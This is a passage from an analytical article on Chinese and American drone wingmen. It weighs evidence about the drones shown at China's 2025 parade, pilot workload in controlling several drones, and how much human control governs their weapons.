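The forward sensor is the easiest role to put into numbers. Take, purely as an illustration, a fighter and an enemy aircraft that approach each other at a combined 1,800 km/h, or half a kilometre per second. A drone flies 80 km ahead of the fighter with a sensor as good as the fighter's own, and reports what it finds immediately. It detects the enemy when the enemy is 80 km further from the fighter than the fighter's own sensor could have managed, so the extra warning is

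80 km ÷ 0.5 km/s = 160 seconds.

Sending the drone ahead is most useful against a stealthy opponent. If the fighter's radar could detect the enemy only at 30 km, the pilot would have 60 seconds before the two aircraft met, compared with 220 seconds with the drone ahead. This calculation slightly overstates the drone's advantage, since an enemy can turn, approach from the side or shoot the drone down first. A drone that searches with radar also reveals its own position, though perhaps not the fighter's.

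A drone that carries missiles can fire from further forward, using target data from another aircraft, while the fighter stays back with its radar off. The drone can then use less expensive sensors, but it depends heavily on the data link. If the enemy shoots it down early, its remaining missiles are lost too.

A defender who mistakes a decoy drone for a piloted fighter may switch on a hidden radar or waste a missile. Stealth is a disadvantage in this role, so a small stealthy drone would need a reflector or transmitter to make its radar echo larger. A decoy can follow a planned route with few orders, which makes this one of the less demanding roles for the pilot and the software.

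A jammer hides other aircraft by drowning out their radar echoes. It has an advantage over the radar because its signal travels only one way, while the radar's must reach the target and return. Moving the jammer closer to the radar strengthens the effect. But jamming also lets the enemy trace the source, and some missiles home in on transmitters. General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, said the first American drone wingmen should probably have some kind of electronic warfare mission, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in March 2023.

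Drones can combine all these jobs in an attack on air defences. A decoy prompts the defenders to turn on a radar, a sensor drone locates it, a jammer covers the approach and an armed drone attacks. Aita describes a smaller version that Chinese designers have considered, in which the FH-97 carries several loitering munitions in its internal bay. These are small drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target.

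Chinese accounts also give different drones different roles. In *中国先进无人机扎堆亮相珠海，美国空军：我们面临一个大问题*, on the models at the Zhuhai airshow in late 2026, the Global Times column Shumiyuan Shihao (2026) described the CH-7, a stealthy flying wing, as a scout that would find targets for distant weapons. It said the GJ-12, a more manoeuvrable attack drone, would suppress air defences, help win control of the air and support ground troops. So far these are only intended roles.

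American drones also seem likely to specialise. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, expected several types of drone to work with piloted aircraft on different tasks. He also warned against treating the drones as replacements for the other three aircraft in an ordinary four-fighter formation, since they may move between controllers and spread out far more.

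### A second crew member or a single pilot

The J-20S, the two-seat version of China's main stealth fighter, the J-20, flew over Beijing during the parade. China Daily, a state newspaper, said the jet's second crew member is responsible for electronic warfare and "guiding unmanned aircraft to hit enemy targets", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Fu Qianshao told the newspaper that one pilot would be too busy in real air combat to handle such extra tasks.

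In the concept Aita describes, artificial intelligence helps the rear-seat crew member process information and control several drones at once. The drones go ahead into dangerous airspace while the J-20S stays far behind. The front-seat pilot can then concentrate on flying and survival. But the crew still need to agree on what the drones are doing, and a long distance between the fighter and its drones makes the data link more vulnerable to jamming.

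Claims about that link need caution. Aita wrote that Chinese officials had emphasised the J-20S's fast connections to ground radars and to BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. The source Aita cites is weak evidence for a technical claim about a military data link, because it is a China.com news article published before the parade, whose headline was a question about whether the aircraft would appear.

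The Global Times column predicts that drones will have only limited autonomy in combat for a long time, so someone will have to direct them. It cites this need as one reason the J-20S and J-16 have a second seat.

The US Air Force is starting with the single-seat F-22. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20, an existing combat drone, over Nevada (Defense One, 2025, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*). The drone's maker, General Atomics, led the demonstration and used its own research money. A year later, an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to a YFQ-44A, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

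Piloted fighters had already flown beside both new American drone types in the summer of 2026, but the pilots did not control the drones. A picture of a drone next to a fighter, Chinese or American, therefore doesn't show that anyone in the fighter was controlling it.

A tablet is a quick way to add drone controls to an old cockpit, but a pilot looking down at it is not looking outside or at the fighter's own displays. TWZ notes that people have questioned whether tablets work well in single-seat combat jets, and that several companies are looking for alternatives. China's second seat is a reasonable answer, though it takes up space and requires another trained person. The United States could partly copy it without a new stealth fighter, since the Air Force is also considering the two-seat F-15E and F-15EX for this role.

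### How many drones can one person direct?

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in its coverage of the Beijing parade that one F-22 pilot can "comfortably" direct up to six wingman drones. It attributed the claim to US Air Force officials and to tests, but did not name the officials or describe the tests. An earlier published source for the number is hard to find.

The tests with six drones were almost certainly simulations. The magazine published the claim in September 2025, before the flight of 21 October that Defense One described as the first time an F-22 pilot had controlled a drone for the wingman programme. Simulators are useful for measuring workload, because researchers can repeat a difficult situation many times at little cost. They are less good at reproducing fear, physical strain and unreliable radio links.

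Six is also only one of many estimates. In January 2025 Kunkel said the workable ratio had turned out larger than the Air Force expected, but that the exact figure was classified. On the same day Jim Taiclet, chief executive of Lockheed Martin, said an F-35 could already control eight drones, though his company makes the F-35 and had an obvious interest in saying so. A 2022 paper from the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower research centre, recommended six or seven drones per fighter.

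Pilots have demonstrated lower ratios in the air. The F-22 pilots in October 2025 and October 2026 each controlled one drone. The Air Force Reserve Command described an air combat exercise in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries. The highest figure is from Steve Fino, an engineer and retired Air Force colonel, who told TWZ in 2022 that one pilot had essentially been controlling four drones in a combat-relevant mission. Fino would not name the customer. These trials are hard to compare because four drones following simple orders may need less attention than one in a complicated fight.

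An illustrative sum shows why the kind of order matters so much. Suppose each drone needs one decision from the pilot every minute, and each decision takes 15 seconds. Six drones then require

6 × 15 = 90 seconds of attention per minute.

One person could not manage six drones. Four would take up all of a pilot's time and leave none to fly the fighter. A pilot who could spare half their time could manage two. On the same assumptions, a second crew member with no other duties could manage four, so even the Chinese arrangement would fall short of six.

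Designers have to remove two-thirds of the pilot's work to fit six drones into 30 seconds of attention per minute. They could cut each decision to five seconds, have the software make two of every three decisions on its own, or let the pilot give one order to the whole group and leave the drones to divide the task. More drones per person therefore require much simpler decisions or more autonomy, and probably both.

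Decisions in combat also tend to come up together, which the average does not reflect. If all six drones need a decision at the same moment, the pilot will not start on the last one for 75 seconds. At the closing speed used earlier, the enemy would be 37.5 km nearer by then.

Kunkel argued that "simple autonomy" with a little artificial intelligence had already reduced the workload enough for each pilot to manage more drones. Simple software can take over many small jobs, such as holding formation or monitoring fuel. It helps less with decisions that the Air Force wants a person to make, especially whether to approve the use of weapons. If all six drones find targets at once, the pilot still has six attacks to consider.

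Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, told the 2026 panel that pilots at first wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. After seeing the software perform hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave broad instructions, which Helfrich compared to a sports team's rehearsed "plays". Jensen said on the same panel that the mental burden was still "quite high" but would fall as the software improved. Because both men were responsible for making the programme succeed, Jensen's admission that the burden was high is more informative than his forecast that it would fall.

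Results since then have mostly favoured the software. In *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, Stassis (2026) reported in November that Hivemind, Shield AI's mission autonomy software, had flown several American drone wingmen in formation and through tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Drones that can coordinate like this could accept one order as a group, which would remove much of the arithmetic problem but not the problem of approving attacks.

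Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, gave his warning about workload a few weeks later, on 1 December 2026. He was speaking at I/ITSEC, an American conference on military training and simulation. TWZ, which had staff at the conference, published the original report, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), the next day.

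Cropsey said that mental load was already overwhelming military operators in general. He also warned that with future wingman drones, "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected" if the Air Force was not careful. He proposed making the choices simple and intuitive, as a phone hides complicated electronics behind an easy screen.

The Global Times column retold the story two days after the speech and added that the Air Force had discovered that its drones' autonomy fell far short of requirements. The column's criticism of single-seat fighters is fair, but in Trevithick's account, Cropsey did not say that the drones' autonomy fell short.

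Cropsey's warning doesn't disprove the claim about six drones either. A pilot might direct six comfortably in a simple simulation but struggle when all their sensors, several other aircraft and a command centre send information at once. Trevithick found it unclear how many drones the Air Force now expects one person to manage, and cited past proposals ranging from three to eight. Until pilots have controlled more in realistic flights, two is the safer number to plan for, and Kelly advised in 2023 that pilots learn with one first.

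### A large drone on its own

Type B, the larger of the two tailless drones in the parade, might fly with a J-20S or without piloted aircraft nearby. Inside Unmanned Systems suggests that a drone this size could have the range and endurance to accompany piloted stealth fighters on long missions, and perhaps to stay in the air longer than they can. That would also make it useful for independent flights.

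On its own, such a drone could receive its task before take-off and fly a planned route to a patrol area. A distant command centre could update the task by satellite and approve attacks when the connection worked. Between messages, the drone would have to search for aircraft, avoid threats, monitor its fuel and decide whether to continue the mission.

A nearby pilot can compare the drone's report with the fighter's own sensors, notice that a supposed enemy is a friendly aircraft, or see that the drone has misunderstood an order. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, staying with a piloted aircraft therefore substantially reduces the demands on the drone's software. A drone flying alone has to recognise its own mistakes, including those caused by a damaged sensor or deception.

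The difficulty of operating alone also depends on the target. A drone sent to attack a fixed radar site can follow a route and check a known location, much as a cruise missile does. Aircraft move, hide and respond to what the drone does, so a plan made before take-off quickly goes out of date. China's official commentary gave Type B the air combat role, which is harder to do alone. If a person must approve every shot, a solo Type B also needs a working long-distance link at the moment of attack, when the enemy has the most reason to jam it.

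## Were the aircraft real, and what has been seen of them since?

A drone on a parade truck might be anything from a finished weapon to an empty shell. On 20 August 2025, Major General Wu Zeke of the parade office told a press conference that everything on display would be "domestically produced active-duty main battle equipment", as Aita quotes him. Wu also held a senior post in the operations bureau of China's joint staff and was well placed to know.

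Taken literally, Wu's claim about the roughly 100 types of equipment meant that each drone had finished development and that a unit already had it for use in war. But the PLA decides for itself what counts as active duty and could apply the term to two or three aircraft in a test unit, so Wu could have been truthful about a drone that was still years from combat. The China Aerospace Studies Institute said in its paper on the parade that some of the systems were probably still in testing.

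Flight, weapons testing and service in a unit each require separate evidence. A prototype can fly for years without dropping a bomb. A drone can hit a target on a test range, with its maker's engineers doing most of the work, long before an ordinary squadron could do the same.

### Airframes or mock-ups

Full-size models have appeared regularly in China's big parades, according to TWZ. A model may represent an aircraft that exists only as a design or one that already flies.

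TWZ thought that Type A and Type B looked like real aircraft and might even be flyable. Photographs of Type A showed an open access panel behind the main landing gear. The analyst Rick Joe thought the landing gear, control surfaces, nozzles, and the wiring and pipes visible inside the fuselage were oddly detailed for a mock-up, but he said this judgement was still to be confirmed.

The open panel is probably the best of these clues. A model maker who wants to impress a crowd will work hard on the nose and the nozzle, which people will photograph, but has little reason to build anything behind a panel that should be shut. It seems more likely that someone left the panel open by mistake than on purpose, although J. Michael Dahm, a specialist on the Chinese military at the Mitchell Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in this parade "nothing was left to chance".

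Detail of this kind can rule out a hollow shell, but not prove that an aircraft flies. Manufacturers also build complete airframes, with real landing gear and pipes, that stay on the ground for training mechanics or for testing how much load they can take before they break. The photographs therefore make it likely that Type A and Type B came from real aircraft programmes, but do not show whether either had ever flown.

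TWZ noticed that the serial numbers painted on the two large drones followed the same pattern as those of an existing air force brigade in the Western Theater Command, which covers China's inland west and the border with India. In that pattern, 53x3x, only the digits marked x change from one aircraft to the next. The painted numbers don't prove that the drones belong to the brigade, and TWZ found no public evidence that any unit was using them "in any meaningful way".

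Dahm thought the numbers might mean that the drones were operational, or at least that a brigade had them for testing and evaluation. He thought a few were probably available for testing or training. He saw no sign of them in front-line units of the Eastern and Southern Theater Commands, which face Taiwan and the South China Sea.

The numbers 53431 and 53432, on the two small wingmen, fit the same pattern. If the serials are genuine, one brigade had four new designs at once. That would be normal for a test unit but very awkward for a front-line brigade, because each type needs its own spare parts, mechanics and training. The serials therefore fit Dahm's more cautious reading better than a literal reading of Wu's statement.

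The organisers did not show the J-36 and J-50 fighter prototypes, which could support Wu. Dahm said that China does not usually fly experimental types in national parades, so perhaps the drones were included because they were further along in development. But the organisers may have applied a lower standard to the ground column, because an unfinished aircraft there could not crash in front of the country's leaders.

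### The FH-97 and the case for mass production

Aita accepted more of the official account than most analysts did. In a commentary dated two days after the parade, Aita called it "highly likely" that the swept-wing wingman was already entering mass production.

Aita took the drone on the truck, based on its shape, to be a redesign of the FH-97, a family of jet drones that the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) had exhibited in successive versions since 2021. Because officials had promised to display only active-duty equipment, Aita inferred that the programme had moved beyond prototypes.

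Without that last premise, the argument shows only that a Chinese company had been working on drones with roughly this outline. The conclusion does not quite follow even if the premise is true, because a few aircraft in a test brigade could fulfill Wu's promise without a production line.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because two Chinese companies can arrive at similar-looking aircraft just as three American companies have. Newdick compares the FH-97 with Kratos's XQ-58A Valkyrie, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue.

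The FH-97's history also gave reason for doubt in 2025. CASC's subsidiary Feihong showed a mock-up of the first version at the Zhuhai airshow in 2021. In November 2022 it presented the FH-97A, which looked much more like Boeing's MQ-28 because it had a different nose and air intakes on the sides instead of the top. (Aita dates the FH-97A's debut to 2024, but Newdick has pictures of it from the 2022 show.) On the day of the parade, The Aviationist reported that observers suspected a marketing exercise for trade fairs because the design had changed so often.

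An FH-97A arrived at Zhuhai in late 2026 as what appeared to be a real aircraft, and Newdick found images of one in flight testing, including a take-off from a runway. Its intake is on top again, as in the first version, and Newdick does not know why Feihong went back to that design. In *第十六届中国航展明日开幕 多款国产先进无人机集中亮相* (2026), Li Bo of CASC told the state radio channel Voice of China that the aircraft can fight other aircraft and attack ground targets, and flies high and just below the speed of sound. Crews can swap its radar, cameras and electronic sensors, and its internal bay can hold air-to-air missiles or bombs. Feihong also says it can find and attack a target by itself once a person has authorised the attack.

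The example at Zhuhai had air force markings. Newdick thinks these markings, if authentic, could mean that the PLA Air Force is considering the aircraft. They are no better as evidence than the serial numbers seen in Beijing.

The FH-97A has a top intake again, so it resembles the parade drone more than it did in 2025. The two still have different numbers of engines, and the link between them remains unproven.

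Aita's case has a problem whether or not the parade drone was an FH-97. If it was, the FH-97 family first appeared in public as a real aircraft fifteen months after the parade, in pictures of test flights, with no military unit announced as operating it. That is late for a drone that was entering mass production in September 2025, though the Chinese military may have kept earlier flights and deliveries secret. If the parade drone was something else, the long FH-97 programme doesn't show how mature that drone was.

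Aita also argued that China might be approaching deployment faster than the United States, whose YFQ-42A had made its first flight only on 27 August 2025. The comparison is inconsistent because it uses a first flight as the milestone for the American drone but an appearance on a truck for the Chinese one.

Aita reported that, as of 2024, many Western analysts took the more cautious view that the FH-97 would not be deployed on a large scale before 2029. Nothing published by December 2026 contradicts that forecast.

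### What became of the 2019 drones

The previous big parade, on 1 October 2019, can be used to check how much an appearance in the column proves. *PLA's Unmanned Warfare Trajectory from 2019 to 2025 Military Parade* (Narang, 2025), a monograph by a retired Indian brigadier, uses it as the starting point for judging the progress of the PLA's uncrewed forces. Two uncrewed aircraft drew most of the foreign attention in 2019, the GJ-11 flying wing and the WZ-8, a rocket-powered reconnaissance drone. Smaller propeller-driven drones were in the same column.

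The WZ-8 was exhibited at Zhuhai in December 2026, when Voice of China gave its ceiling as 20,000 m and its speed as Mach 2. The commentator Fu Qianshao said that it could fly quickly out to sea to find warships, and return after an attack to see what had been hit. These statements describe a role and give round performance figures, but they are not evidence that the aircraft has flown missions.

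Much more is known about the GJ-11. TWZ lists it among designs that first appeared in parades as mock-ups and later became real weapons, and reports that a less refined version had already been flying for years by 2019. Even if the exhibit was a model, it represented a real programme, so a parade mock-up is not necessarily a fake.

The GJ-11 appeared at the Zhuhai airshow in 2021, and in August 2024 The Aviationist reported images of one in flight. In November 2025 the PLA Air Force released a short film for its 76th anniversary that showed a GJ-11 flying in formation with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare aircraft. According to Global Times, the air force also revealed with the film that the GJ-11 had entered service.

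On 9 November 2026, the military channel of China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, reported that two operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, had hit the target with the first round in the GJ-11's first live-fire strike mission. They were among the first female drone operators trained by the air force itself, and had retrained on the GJ-11 in five months. They worked from a command cabin on the ground, which a transport aircraft can carry to the front. Training sessions in the cabin usually last more than six hours.

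*China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) treats the strike and the flights with J-16 and J-20 fighters as the two main claims in the new publicity. *Our Best Look Yet at China's GJ-11 UCAV* (Satam, 2026) notes that there was already evidence of several airframes, which makes it hard to dismiss the GJ-11 as a single showpiece.

The commentator Zhang Xuefeng said that the strike took place in training and meant that the GJ-11 had achieved combat capability, according to Global Times. That claim goes further than the public evidence. State media did not give the date, the range or the type of target, and there is no indication that anyone was jamming the drone or shooting at it. A single hit is also weak evidence of reliability, because a weapon that misses half the time will still hit with its first round half the time. Song Zhongping, another Chinese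 commentator, was more careful and said only that the GJ-11 had "likely" achieved combat and support capability.

The flights with fighters also need careful interpretation, since aircraft can fly side by side for a camera without exchanging data. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods* provides better evidence of practical work. A maintainer in the brigade, which is based at Wuhu in eastern China, said the unit had helped test new methods for the J-20 and drones to penetrate defended airspace together. This is one person's account, but it connects a particular fighter brigade to the trials. The institute dates combat units' involvement to as early as 2024. The GJ-11 is the obvious candidate for the drone, though that is a guess.

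According to the official account, the GJ-11 has flown, hit a target and entered service. The announcement that it was in service came just over six years after its parade. If the drones shown in September 2025 take as long, their entry into service would be announced in late 2031.

This is a single case, so it is a rough guide at best. The air force may have had the GJ-11 in service for some time before announcing it, which would make the real delay shorter, and Chinese industry now has more experience with such aircraft. But the GJ-11 had a head start, because an earlier version was flying years before it was paraded. There was no comparable record of flights for most of the new jets in 2025.

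### The parade drones since September 2025

The table is current as of 6 December 2026, the day before the Zhuhai airshow opened. A dash means there is no good public evidence either way. The last two aircraft are included for comparison. The GJ-11 itself was not in the 2025 parade column, and the FH-97A has no proven link to it.

| Aircraft | Official name | Flying | Weapon use | Service in a unit |
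|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval flying wing | GJ-21 | Yes, including from a ship | – | – |
| Reconnaissance and strike drone | – | Similar types fly | – | – |
| Swept-wing wingman | – | – | – | – |
| Diamond-wing wingman | Probably GJ-12 | – | – | Air force type, no unit named |
| Type A | – | – | – | – |
| Type B | – | One doubtful video | – | – |
| Shipborne helicopter | Probably Wuzhi-2 | – | – | Navy type, no unit named |
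| GJ-11 | GJ-11 | Yes | One reported hit in training | Announced in November 2025 |
| FH-97A | FH-97A | Yes | – | – |

The GJ-21 has made the most visible progress. Global Times reported that in late October 2026 it took off from and landed on the *Sichuan*, the amphibious assault ship that analysts had expected it to use. Janes had earlier identified a GJ-21 mock-up on the same ship. A crew can use a mock-up to practise moving and parking the aircraft on deck without risking a real one, so its presence is consistent with the reported flights.

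These trials are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Wu's statement. More than fourteen months after the parade organisers had described the drone as active-duty equipment, it had only just begun to work with its ship, and the state press presented the ship landing as a breakthrough. The *Sichuan* was not yet in service either. On 6 December 2026 the Yangtse Evening Post, which carried the Voice of China report, reported in a headline that the ship would soon join the navy's combat forces.

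The helicopter in the parade was probably the Wuzhi-2 (无直-2). China Youth Daily (2026), in *无人装备成为中国航展“明星展品”*, reported from Zhuhai that the navy was showing the Wuzhi-2 for the first time, and called it China's first domestically developed shipborne uncrewed helicopter. If it is the first, the one in the parade was almost certainly the same type, though the newspaper did not make the connection.

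Its listed jobs are to accompany warships, scout, point out targets, relay communications, help search for submarines, correct gunfire and assess damage. The list does not include attack or transport, which outside observers had suggested in 2025. Voice of China highlighted its folding rotor blades, which save space on a ship.

The reconnaissance and strike drone from the parade is still unidentified. The air force brought two armed reconnaissance drones, the GJ-3A and GJ-3B, to Zhuhai. Fu told Voice of China that both carry weapons that mostly weigh 50 to 100 kg, and that the B model has a more powerful engine and more antennas, so it may do more of the scouting. Both are in the same broad class as the parade drone, but the accounts from Zhuhai do not link either model to it.

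### The GJ-12

On 2 December 2026 Liang reported that CCTV had filmed two unfamiliar stealth drones in the outdoor exhibition area at Zhuhai. One had not appeared in public before. The other had been in the Beijing parade, and its designation was still undisclosed.

Late in the evening on the day after the parade, the Global Times column was already discussing a drone called the GJ-12, with an intake on its back. On 4 December CCTV announced in *倒计时3天！这些神秘装备即将揭晓* (2026) that the parade's "mystery drone" was the GJ-12. China Youth Daily added that the drone had been introduced at the parade with only four characters, *wuren liaoji* ("unmanned wingman").

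So the designation does belong to a parade drone. The Chinese reports may all come from the same military source, but one such source is enough to confirm a designation because the PLA names its own aircraft.

It is less certain which parade drone this is. The official parade commentary used a different term, roughly "air domination", for Type A and Type B, so an aircraft introduced as a wingman should be one of the two small drones. Zhang Junshe, who examined the Zhuhai aircraft for Liang, described a smooth, pointed nose, and CCTV said the designers had hidden the engine nozzle. Both details fit the diamond-winged drone, which has a sharp nose and a slit-like exhaust, better than the thicker swept-wing one. The aircraft is probably the diamond-winged drone, and a clear photograph of the serial number would settle the question.

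If it is right, the swept-wing drone that Aita thought was entering mass production still has no official name. There has also been no confirmed public sighting of it since the parade.

China Youth Daily describes the GJ-12 (GJ for *gongji*, "attack") as the air force's new-generation stealth wingman, able to carry guided weapons against aircraft and surface targets. The news portal China.com, in *珠海航展三型隐身无人机同台有何意味* (2026), said that the GJ-12, the FH-97A and the CH-7 flying wing were at the Zhuhai airshow as real aircraft. The source is not strong, but the claim is plausible.

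None of this shows the GJ-12 flying or releasing a weapon. A designation is a sign that the military has plans for the type, but it does not prove that the aircraft is in service. The GJ-11 had its designation for years before the air force announced that it was in use.

On the Chinese side, Song Zhongping told Global Times in mid-November 2026 that drones able to accompany fighters into air combat as genuine wingmen were still under development and "not yet a reality". He said they would need highly advanced artificial intelligence, and distinguished them from drones that the crew of a piloted aircraft could direct to scout or strike further away.

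Song does not speak for the air force, but state media quote him regularly and he has no obvious reason to belittle Chinese equipment. The GJ-12 could still be in service as the simpler kind of partner. His remark is hard to reconcile with Type A and Type B being in active service, since the commentary presented them as aircraft for winning control of the air.

### Type A and Type B

There has been no confirmed public sighting of either large tailless drone since the parade. China has not released an official designation for either, and there are no reports of a weapons test or of a unit that uses them. The Chinese accounts of the uncrewed aircraft at Zhuhai do not mention them.

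The only footage that may show one of the drones in flight predates the parade. A video that circulated online in July 2025 shows a tailless aircraft with a diamond-like wing flying in formation with a Y-8 or Y-9, a Chinese four-engine turboprop. A second turboprop follows them. TWZ could not establish where or when the video was filmed, and saw only "very broad similarities" between the aircraft and one of the drones in the June satellite image of the parade training base.

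The wing of the aircraft in the video would suit Type B. But if that aircraft was the one at the base, it was probably too small, because the drones there appeared to be much smaller than Type B. China was also testing at least one other tailless jet in 2025, and TWZ could not tell whether it had a pilot. Some tailless Chinese drone very likely flew before the parade, but the video is poor evidence that it was Type B. Six weeks after the video appeared, The Aviationist still listed Type B among the aircraft that nobody had spotted in flight.

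A similar airframe photographed at a Shenyang aircraft factory in January 2025 is a somewhat better clue. If it was a Type B, then eight months before the parade it was at a site that builds and tests aircraft, which is more likely for a prototype than for a display model.

The lack of news since then is weak evidence that either aircraft failed. The GJ-11 did not appear at the Zhuhai airshow until two years after its own parade, and a military with a promising air combat drone has good reason to test it out of public view. TWZ suggested in 2025 that either aircraft might be a demonstrator that China never meant to put into service. If the two are competing for the same role, the losing design might never join a unit, even if it was a real aircraft in September 2025.

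## Can these drones fight without human control?

No public evidence shows that any drone in the Beijing parade can choose a target and attack it without a person's permission, and the official descriptions included no such claim. China is working on weapons that need less human control, but most of what outsiders know about that work concerns other drones, software and research projects.

### What the commentary and the Times described

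Xinhua introduced the aerial drones with a slogan about artificial intelligence competing in air and space, then said they could attack covertly, cover wide areas and carry out *zizhu xietong*, "autonomous coordination". State media have translated the last phrase in different ways. CGTN, the state broadcaster's English-language channel, wrote in *China showcases unmanned aerial combat weapons* (2025) that the drones could "automatically coordinate with one another". Liang wrote of "autonomous collaboration" in Global Times in December 2026. The word *zizhu* is fairly flexible. In the sentence after the one about coordination, Xinhua used it to mean that China had developed the drones itself.

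The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, published in April 2026, described drones that "could autonomously fly alongside fighter jets into battle". This phrase refers to autonomous flight, but readers could easily take it to mean that the drones would also attack autonomously, especially since the article went on to describe AI weapons in general as reducing human involvement in decisions such as when to hit a moving target. The article gave no details of how the parade drones would fire.

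Xinhua used stronger words for equipment elsewhere in the column. It credited the navy's uncrewed boats, submarines and minelayers with autonomous detection and identification, and said a new sea mine could identify and attack targets autonomously.

| Source | Subject | Wording | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | Aerial drones | "autonomous coordination" | Working together |
| CGTN | Aerial drones | "automatically coordinate with one another" | Working together |
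| Liang | Aerial drones | "autonomous collaboration" | Working together |
| The New York Times | Aerial drones | "autonomously fly alongside fighter jets into battle" | Flying |
| Xinhua | Naval drones | "autonomous detection and identification" | Finding targets |
| Xinhua | Sea mine | "autonomous identification, autonomous attack" | Finding and attacking targets |

So the writers had a phrase for autonomous attack and did not use it for the aircraft, but this is only weak evidence that the aircraft lack the ability. Mines have always exploded without a human command, so announcing one that attacks by itself reveals little, while the PLA might prefer not to disclose that a jet can do the same.

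The boldest Chinese claim came from the commentator Zhang Xuefeng, who told Fan and Liu that the uncrewed air-combat aircraft, the group that includes Type A and Type B, had a very strong ability to fight independently in the air. Zhang reasoned that remote control would be too slow for air combat, so these aircraft "may" have more advanced AI. It is just as possible that the job requires a great deal of autonomy and the drones cannot do it yet. The same article described the smaller wingmen more modestly, as machines that gather and filter information to help a pilot decide.

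### From flying to firing

Automatic flight control is the easiest function to confirm. The GJ-11 and its naval version, the GJ-21, have both flown, and a tailless aircraft needs a computer to make constant small corrections, so software must make at least those. Otherwise, the GJ-11 seems to depend heavily on people. Global Times, citing state television, reported that operators control the entire flight from a command cabin and send instructions to manage the aircraft's attitude (how far the nose points up or down and how steeply the aircraft banks).

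If the television report is exact, a GJ-11 crew does more of the flying than the operator of the American YFQ-44A, who presses a button and monitors the aircraft. But the report may be imprecise, because an operator who only enters a new heading is also managing attitude in a loose sense. There are no confirmed flights of Type A or Type B, so outsiders have no evidence of how much human control either needs.

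Autonomous navigation is harder to judge. All the parade drones could presumably follow stored routes, as cruise missiles have for decades. Navigating after an enemy has jammed satellite signals is much more difficult, and the public Chinese accounts of these aircraft do not describe how they would do it. The GJ-21's reported landing on the *Sichuan* is a small clue to its autonomy. Software probably guided much of the approach, because a ship's deck moves and a person steering over a data link sees the movement slightly late.

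The evidence for formation flying is the air force's film of a GJ-11 beside a J-20 and a J-16D, and the maintainer's account of trials with a J-20 brigade. Neither shows who or what kept the drone in position. Its crew could have steered it from the control cabin, or it could have followed a preplanned route. Small drones were already flying in formation by 2016, when a Chinese supplier flew 67 of them in unison at the Zhuhai airshow, according to The New York Times. They were shown destroying a missile launcher only in a separate animated film.

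Coordination, the ability in the parade commentary, goes further because the drones have to divide up the work. Suppose two drones have orders to jam two radars, A and B. Drone 1 is 20 km from A and 30 km from B. Drone 2 is 25 km from A and 60 km from B. If each drone heads for the nearer radar, both go to A and nobody jams B. Software can instead compare the total distance for each way of sharing out the radars:

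Drone 1 to A, drone 2 to B: 20 + 60 = 80 km

Drone 1 to B, drone 2 to A: 30 + 25 = 55 km

If a drone picks the second of two radars by itself, the drones have coordinated autonomously, but a person still chose both radars and ordered the mission. Coordinating dozens of drones against moving targets takes far more computation, but it still doesn't require software to decide what to attack.

*Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of Chinese coordination software. It describes Hongshan, a mission management system made by Feihong, the company behind the FH-97A. Feihong used the original version in 2024 to demonstrate coordinated swarm flights. According to Liang, the upgraded version connects drones with uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, combines their intelligence and uses AI to generate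 strike plans. Feihong planned to send orders from the airshow to a base in Inner Mongolia about 2,600 km away. It also planned to show the machines forming their own groups and responding to changing conditions, but the complete operation would be simulated. Liang does not connect Hongshan to any drone from the parade.

The commentator Song Zhongping told Liang that machines at the far end of such a network must make some decisions themselves to compensate for satellite delays. A signal sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the drone, and the reply takes as long again. In that half-second, an aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers about 120 m. The delay would seriously handicap someone steering the drone through a close dogfight, which is a good reason to automate the flying. But it hardly matters when someone is approving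 a long-range missile shot, so it does little to justify automating that approval.

Even if Type B's nose sensor detects something warm, the software still has to identify the object and determine whose side it is on. No public test has shown any of the parade drones doing either.

### Who decides to fire?

In the only publicly reported live strike by a GJ-11, two operators worked the aircraft from the command cabin with their colleagues. State media presented the hit as proof of the crew's skill, which suggests that the drone didn't pick the target itself. The operator Shi Xiaoran, whom Global Times quoted from the television report, spoke of both a "smart brain" that perceives the battlefield and people's "precise control of equipment". Because this was one crew's training strike, it doesn't rule out that the GJ-11 could attack in another way.

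Feihong's statement that the FH-97A can attack by itself once a person has authorised it is ambiguous. One reading is that the drone finds an aircraft, the operator approves an attack on that aircraft, and the drone carries it out. This would be close to the American arrangement and would keep a human in the loop.

On the other reading, the operator first authorises the drone to attack hostile aircraft in some area, and the drone then looks for them. A person has still authorised the attack, but without knowing which aircraft the drone will shoot at or when. Unless the operator had limited the attack to a specific group of targets, the human would no longer be in the loop in the usual American sense. Newdick's paraphrase lists detection among the steps after authorisation, which fits this reading slightly better, but one sentence from a manufacturer at an airshow is not enough to settle the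 question.

The Global Times column's forecast of limited autonomy is more useful here because it covers a drone from the parade, the GJ-12. The columnist was defending China's use of two-seat fighters, which is easier to justify if drones need supervision. But a Chinese state newspaper had little to gain by understating Chinese drones' abilities in the week of the country's main airshow. Song's remark in November that genuine air-combat wingmen were "not yet a reality" also supports the forecast.

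### Dozens of drones without human input

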